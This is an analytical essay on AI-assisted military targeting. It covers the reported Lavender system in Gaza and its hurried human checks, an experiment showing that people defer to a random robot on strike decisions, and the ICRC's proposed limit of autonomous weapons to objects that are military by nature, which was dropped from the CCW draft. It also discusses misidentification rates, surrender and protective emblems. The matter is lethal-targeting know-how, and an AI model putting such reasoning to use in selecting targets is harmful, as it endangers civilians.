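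The sample of 300 people was large enough that chance alone would seldom shift the result by more than three or four percentage points. The larger problem is that the article does not make clear what the staff counted as correct. It describes the 90 per cent as accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the other 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. A civil defence worker on Hamas's payroll would be a correct result under the first description and a mistake under the second. The staff presumably also relied on Israeli intelligence files, which may have contained some of the same errors as the data that Lavender used.

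The check also couldn't detect later changes. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted officers when they came home. If the phone had changed hands, Lavender could have rated the militant correctly and the bomb would still hit somebody else's house.

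### Twenty seconds and the military's denial

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly listening to make sure the voice on the phone was a man's. The officers assumed any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed wings had no female members. This check would catch a phone a militant had given to his wife but not one he had given to his brother, and it can't distinguish a fighter from an ambulance driver.

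Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking them for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or ten eight-hour days for 77 analysts. Ten minutes may still be too little to establish what a man does for Hamas, but the military had time for more than a voice check. One officer defended the practice by saying that junior militants weren't worth the time.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. The Washington Times (2024) quotes a statement that the IDF "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether a person is one. Four days later, according to UPI (2024), a spokesman defended Lavender as a tool for collecting and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets. The IDF has also called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives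 eligible to attack". The IDF says an analyst must independently verify every target.

The flat denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture a Unit 8200 officer gave in Tel Aviv in 2023. He described a program that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He said the military had used it in May 2021, and that people made the final decisions. The lecture shows that the IDF had such a program before the war, but not how officers used Lavender during it.

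Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that both accounts may be accurate because the IDF describes how the process was meant to work and the officers describe what they did. This seems the most plausible reading, since a rule requiring an independent check doesn't prove that anyone did the check. He also calculates from Israeli announcements that the air force struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours, too many in his view for the available lawyers to review carefully. That is weaker evidence about Lavender, because those strikes came before the military reportedly approved automatic use of Lavender's lists.

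In a reply to Elliott, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that armies don't need a lawyer for every target and that anonymous sources may be biased. The sources disagree in places. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, but others said the army got approval to rely on the program at about that time. These conflicts make it uncertain how many people died this way and when, but several officers described the ratings and the quick checks in similar terms.

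### What has emerged since 2024

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the IDF's systems, and that there is no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Human Rights Watch (2024), which also had no access to the systems, concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

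In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported on a classified Israeli database of named militants. In May 2025 the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, equal to 17 per cent of the 53,000 deaths Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. The IDF said the reported figures were wrong. The percentage can't be used as Lavender's success rate, because many of the dead were relatives and neighbours of the people the military meant to kill, and some dead fighters may never have been identified. The database also uses the military's own labels, so a man wrongly listed as a militant would count as a dead militant if he were killed.

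More is now known about the data behind such programs. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and in September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the services it provided to an Israeli military unit. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, has published an analysis that also describes large-scale facial recognition in Gaza. Facial recognition can help confirm who a man is and might reveal that his phone has changed hands, but it can't show whether he fights.

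Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written ahead of a 2026 conference on the UN treaty that restricts certain weapons, calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until they have agreed on rules. It also calls on them to disclose which systems they use and what harm these cause. Disclosing the training labels and thresholds would be especially useful, because an error rate is hard to interpret without them.

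### When the machine disagrees

A human check is more useful if people are willing to overrule the program. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this willingness in two experiments published in 2024, using students in a laboratory and people recruited online. The participants imagined they were operating an armed drone. They saw a quick series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had been. A robot gave its own answer, and the participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire.

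The robot's answers were random. When its answer differed from theirs, people reversed their judgement in most cases, about two-thirds according to the university's summary. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on first answers to about 50 per cent on final answers. Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. The team had shown participants photographs of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously.

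Some deference was reasonable. If a person thinks a partner is as reliable as he is, each answer is equally likely to be right when they disagree, and changing his mind does no harm on average. But people who gave way two-thirds of the time were treating the robot as more reliable than themselves, without evidence that it was. They were also remembering a symbol they had barely seen, which is very different from assessing an intelligence file. They weren't trained analysts, and nobody would die if they were wrong.

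The officers who used Lavender had better reason than the participants to trust the program, because a check had found it mostly right. But by their own account, the officers usually had no earlier judgement to compare with its rating. The participants had a memory of the picture, and they stuck to that memory in about a third of disagreements.

### Known individuals and members of a class

One argument from the philosophy of science is that militaries shouldn't use machine learning to classify people as terrorists. Governments and scholars don't agree on what terrorism is, so whoever labels the training data builds in their own view. Models of terrorism also differ on which features matter, which makes it hard to check one against another. And a model can gradually stop measuring what its designers intended as behaviour or the meaning of the term changes. The objection doesn't apply to software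 that looks for a particular known person, such as Osama bin Laden, because that search doesn't require a theory of terrorism.

The point about definitions applies more to Lavender than to SKYNET. Lavender's trainers had to decide whether a rescue worker was a Hamas operative, and their decision affected every rating. SKYNET's class, "courier for al-Qaeda's leaders", was fairly clear. Its main problems were that couriers were rare and examples were few, which even a perfect definition wouldn't have fixed.

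The war in Gaza may well have made frequent changes of phone and address a weaker sign of militancy. Suppose that in peacetime 60 per cent of militants and 6 per cent of other people have this habit. Knowing that someone has it would then multiply the odds that they are a militant by ten. After the war forces nearly everyone from their homes, the figures might be 80 and 70 per cent, and the habit would barely change the odds. If Lavender used the features in the commander's guide and had learned from pre-war data, it could have given people high ratings because they were displaced.

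The exception for known individuals is less safe than it sounds. The whistleblower Daniel Hale worked on a US programme in Afghanistan that located named targets by their phones. Fitzgerald, citing a leaked Pentagon report, writes that nearly 90 per cent of the people killed over five months weren't the intended targets. Some may have been other fighters, and many may have been standing near the target, so this isn't a rate of mistaken identity. But Hale leaked the documents because the strikes so often killed the wrong people. B. blamed most of Lavender's mistakes on phones that had changed hands. If he was right, limiting the software to known militants wouldn't have prevented most of those mistakes.

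## The proposal to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature

One proposal for autonomous weapons would let machines select only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles, which form something close to a class defined by appearance. People would decide about any target whose status depends on its use, purpose or location, so they would still make the judgments about function and intent. Lavender's users needed to make such a judgment about what each man did for Hamas, which his phone records couldn't establish.

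The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has pressed for this limit in Geneva, where governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The limit appeared in early drafts of the text from those talks but was gone by July 2026.

### The ICRC's two provisions

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed a new measure on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS): "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." The ICRC's examples of objects that are military by nature are missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

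The ICRC's main reason is that other targets can lose their military status after someone activates a weapon but before it strikes. Its example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be back in ordinary service when the weapon finds it. Such a label could go out of date much faster than the one at Minab. If 5% of the buses still in military use returned to civilian use each hour, about a quarter would be civilian after six hours. A tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object in that time, though the ICRC claims only that the risk is "significantly lower" for objects that are military by nature.

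The delay matters because nobody checks each target after activation. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that commanders must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time it is active. They can do this for enemy warships in a stretch of open sea, but hardly for "vehicles that soldiers are using", because the signs of military use depend on the situation and don't fit a general target profile.

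According to the same paper, armed forces already come close to following the rule. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and people supervise almost all of these weapons and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The rule would therefore have little effect on most existing systems and would mainly restrict weapons that states might want to build next.

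The ICRC's other provision would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The first part closely follows the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't put civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, at significant risk of unlawful attack. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them. The ban wouldn't protect a tank's crew from a weapon whose target profile represents tanks.

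### How the limit left the draft

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The group had to agree by consensus, so a single state could block a provision. The limit changed as follows:

| Version | Limit on targets |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Military objectives by nature |
| May 2025 | Military objectives by nature, on the ICRC's account |
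| December 2025 | "Military objects", within a defined perimeter |
| July 2026 | The limit to objectives by nature is gone |
| September 2026, adopted | Probably still gone |

Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) gives the first version. Article 36 interprets it as an attempt to deal with weapons that target people, a problem it thought needed much fuller treatment.

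The ICRC cites the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as another version that contained the limit, but the wording there was already just "military objects", a term that Additional Protocol I doesn't define. If it means the same as "military objectives", a bus full of soldiers qualifies, and the provision adds nothing to the existing duty to attack only military objectives. If it means objects built for military use, it comes close to the earlier limit. The provision was also a recommendation, since it was in a list of measures that states "should" take.

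It is unclear whether the chair meant to weaken the limit. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, lists the main changes that the chair described to observers that January. The chair presented the changes to this part of the draft mostly as streamlining and didn't single out the limit on targets, though the list isn't complete.

The convention's 128 parties agreed on the final elements on the night of 4 September, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The following week, in den Bosch summarised them for diplomats preparing the review conference. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he listed human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but no limit on types of target. A short summary could omit such a limit, but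 the July draft had already dropped it, and Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The same negotiations are unlikely to have restored a stricter rule.

### Which states stood in the way

Neither the ICRC nor Austria named the states responsible, so the best evidence is what governments said about similar provisions. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that Russia accepted limits on types of target as one way for people to control a weapon, but wanted each state to choose its own methods. In September 2026, Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. A binding limit to targets that are military by nature conflicts with both positions.

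The American position is harder to infer. In 2025 the United States, Israel and Russia opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and the United States objected that existing law contains no such requirement. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, adds that in March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Its legal objection would also apply to the by-nature limit, since existing law lets an army attack a bus carrying enemy soldiers, whatever weapon the army uses. The ICRC describes its two provisions as additions to existing law. But the United States also asked for specific measures to help states apply the law, and it could have accepted a limit on targets as one of them.

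Other governments also wanted to avoid new duties. Shortly before the group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that the elements neither create legal obligations nor expand existing ones, according to a United Nations transcript. This doesn't prove who asked to remove the limit, but Russia is the most likely opponent.

The review conference began on 16 November and ended in the early hours of the 21st. Anews reports that the conference gave the expert group two years to produce an international instrument and recommend whether that instrument should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations also rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала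 домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that more than 100 states had wanted a treaty, and cites the Guardian's report that Russia dragged out the talks.

The limit could return during those two years, but how much it would cover depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons. An ordinary anti-vehicle mine reacts to a school bus as readily as to a tank, so its users could hardly comply with a by-nature limit. The United States argues that contact mines don't "identify" a target, and the December 2025 draft covers only weapons that identify targets. Austria warned in 2025 that adding "identify" to the definition would exclude four of the five loitering munitions (weapons that circle while looking for a target) in one of the chair's papers.

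### Whether the weapon has found a tank

Knowing that tanks are military doesn't show that a particular object is a tank. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines the duty under Additional Protocol I to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. He divides it into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and identifying the particular person or object that is the target. The duty concerns the actual object the weapon will attack. When someone sends a weapon to look for a type of target, nobody yet knows which object that will be, so on Sari's account nobody can complete the verification at that point.

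Lawyers can decide before an attack that rocket launchers are military by nature, but a weapon that searches for them still has to tell a launcher from a lorry, and many launchers are lorries with a rack of tubes on the back. If the weapon recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers, then in an area with two launchers and 500 lorries it would on average pick out 1.9 launchers and five lorries. Only about 28 per cent of its targets would be launchers. The by-nature rule doesn't change this figure, because everyone involved already meant to attack only launchers.

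The ICRC would also limit where and for how long the weapon operates, and would allow its use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. These limits do more than the by-nature rule to prevent attacks on lorries mistaken for launchers. With five lorries in the area instead of 500, about 97 per cent of the targets would be launchers. A treaty that kept only one of these measures would leave a large gap, because the by-nature rule deals with objects whose status changes, while the limits on place deal with objects that the weapon misidentifies.

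Sari's argument also affects proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm for the military advantage expected. A commander has to weigh the value of a target against the danger to people nearby. If a target launcher might be in a wood or beside a clinic, the commander can't fully do this until the weapon has found it.

### Tanks that have changed hands or stopped fighting

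A weapon may identify an object correctly even when attacking it makes no sense. In August 2022 Ukraine lined Kyiv's main street with wrecked Russian tanks, and families came to look at them. The wrecks still looked like tanks but no longer contributed to military action, and a weapon set to attack tanks would have fired into a crowd.

A tank abandoned in a field is a harder case. The enemy might recover it, so destroying it can bring a military advantage. But videos from 2022 show Ukrainian farmers towing away abandoned Russian vehicles with tractors, and a strike on such a vehicle could kill the farmer.

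Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks, and both have put captured ones into service, so a target profile based on shape fits tanks on both sides. The by-nature rule would still help protect civilians, but the weapon would need some other way to avoid killing its own side's crews.

Camouflage mostly causes a weapon to miss real targets. Since 2024, some Russian crews have covered their tanks with sheets of metal, which makes them look like moving sheds. A commander who widens the target profile to include these tanks will also include more farm buildings and machinery.

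Decoys have the opposite effect. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials said Russia wasted cruise missiles on them. Such a strike may harm nobody in an empty field, but it can kill civilians if the decoy is near houses.

It is also unclear which objects are military by nature. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I included buildings occupied by armed forces in the category. On that reading, a house would qualify once officers set up a command post in it, and the machine would again have to determine how an object was being used. A treaty could avoid this by listing the permitted types of object, though states would then have to keep the list up to date.

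### Cars and motorcycles in Ukraine

The rule would stop autonomous weapons from attacking many military targets. Drones have made armoured vehicles easy to find and destroy in Ukraine, and since 2024 Russian troops have increasingly attacked on motorcycles and quad bikes and in ordinary cars. Ukrainian units have relied on donated pickups and vans since 2022. These vehicles are lawful targets when soldiers use them, but they aren't military by nature. An autonomous weapon that followed the rule couldn't attack 20 motorcycles racing towards a trench. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would probably have the same effect, since a profile of a moving motorcycle will nearly always include its rider.

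Supporters can reply that this is what the rule is for. A family leaving a village near the front may drive the same make of car down the same road as an assault team, and fear of drones gives both a reason to drive fast, so the car's appearance and speed are weak evidence of who is in it. Under the rule, an operator who had seen soldiers get into the car could still attack it, but a machine couldn't search on its own for cars to attack.

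An army that faces heavy jamming may object that its operators lose contact with their drones before the drones can strike. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that merely locks on to a target somebody has already chosen isn't an autonomous weapon, so an operator could still select a motorcycle and let the drone finish the attack after the signal fails. But the army couldn't send out hundreds of drones, with few operators, to hunt for motorcycles autonomously, which would be a serious loss for a country short of soldiers. LB.ua reports that Ukraine was nevertheless among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, though this doesn't show what it thinks of the by-nature limit.

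The rule might also encourage soldiers to use civilian vehicles, since autonomous weapons would not be allowed to attack them. For now this effect is probably small, because soldiers already choose motorcycles and cars for being cheap and fast, and human operators could still attack those vehicles. The effect could grow if armies came to depend on autonomous weapons for most of their strikes.

Leaving decisions about these vehicles to people protects civilians only if those people try to spare them. UN investigators concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around the city of Kherson, including people in cars. Those operators could see their targets on a screen. A by-nature limit on autonomous weapons wouldn't have affected them. It wouldn't apply to software like Maven or Lavender either, because the ICRC treats tools that help people choose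 targets as a separate subject.

### Emblems a machine can detect

A complementary idea is to mark the things that a weapon must not attack. The red cross has made the function of military medical services visible since 1864. Even a weapon restricted to military vehicles would need such marks to distinguish armoured ambulances from troop carriers, because the two may have the same hull.

A painted cross is easy to see in daylight but may not show up on a thermal camera, because its red and white parts can be almost the same temperature. The technical annex to Additional Protocol I, as amended in 1993, advises painting the red over a black primer so that infrared instruments can detect the cross. It also provides for blue flashing lights, radio signals and radar identification, mainly for medical aircraft and ships. Under proposals for a multi-frequency emblem, a weapon could detect the same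 mark with an ordinary camera, a thermal camera or radar.

This could help human crews too. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military later said that the building had no recognised medical emblem that the crew could see at night. The hospital was on a no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list, and the aircraft's communications then failed. The crew might still have seen an infrared mark on the roof.

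The digital emblem that the ICRC has been developing since 2020 is meant to protect computers. It would show anyone planning a cyberattack that a hospital's servers belong to a medical service. In 2023 Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich published a design that uses cryptographic signatures to make the emblem hard to forge. It also lets attackers look for the emblem without revealing themselves, since they might otherwise not look at all. Linker and Basin analysed the design mathematically against an opponent who controls the network, and experts invited by the ICRC judged that it could work. These assessments dealt with security and don't show how often a drone would detect a physical mark through smoke or receive a radio signal during jamming.

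### Recognising surrender

Surrender is harder to mark, because a soldier may decide to give up only seconds before a strike. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on the island of Faylaka surrendered to an American drone, and Ukraine has published instructions for surrendering to its drones since 2022. Because people were watching the video in both cases, the cases show that soldiers can signal to a distant operator, but not that software can recognise the signal. A program could learn to detect raised hands or a white flag and still miss a man who can't give either signal because his arms are injured.

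The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2015 that a weapon's inability to recognize surrender matters less if the target has very little time to surrender between launch and impact. It matters much more for a weapon that searches for hours. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would remove most of the problem, but the crew of a tank may also want to surrender, and armies have no standard signal for a tank's surrender that a machine could detect.

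### False marks and unmarked civilians

Combatants have a reason to fake any mark that stops an attack. In 2008, a member of a Colombian team wore a red cross emblem during an operation to free hostages from the FARC guerrillas, as Colombia's president later admitted. Pretending to have protected status in order to kill or capture an enemy is a war crime. A digital signature makes a mark harder to forge, but it shows only that some authority approved the mark, not that an approved ambulance is carrying patients.

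Marks also don't protect civilians from attackers who want to hit them or don't care whether they do. In March 2022, an air strike destroyed the theatre in Mariupol although the people sheltering there had painted the Russian word for "children" on the ground outside in letters large enough to read from the air.

Most civilians have no mark at all. The red cross is for medical and religious personnel, their vehicles and their buildings, and a few other emblems cover civil defence, cultural property and works such as dams. A farmer's car isn't entitled to any of them. Suppose one civilian vehicle in 100 carries a protective mark and no military target does. Finding no mark on a vehicle then multiplies the odds that it is military by

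$$\frac{1}{0.99} \approx 1.01$$

which is almost no change. If every civilian could get a mark, its absence would be better evidence, but soldiers could also get one more easily. A family whose transmitter had a flat battery would then look more like a target than it does today.
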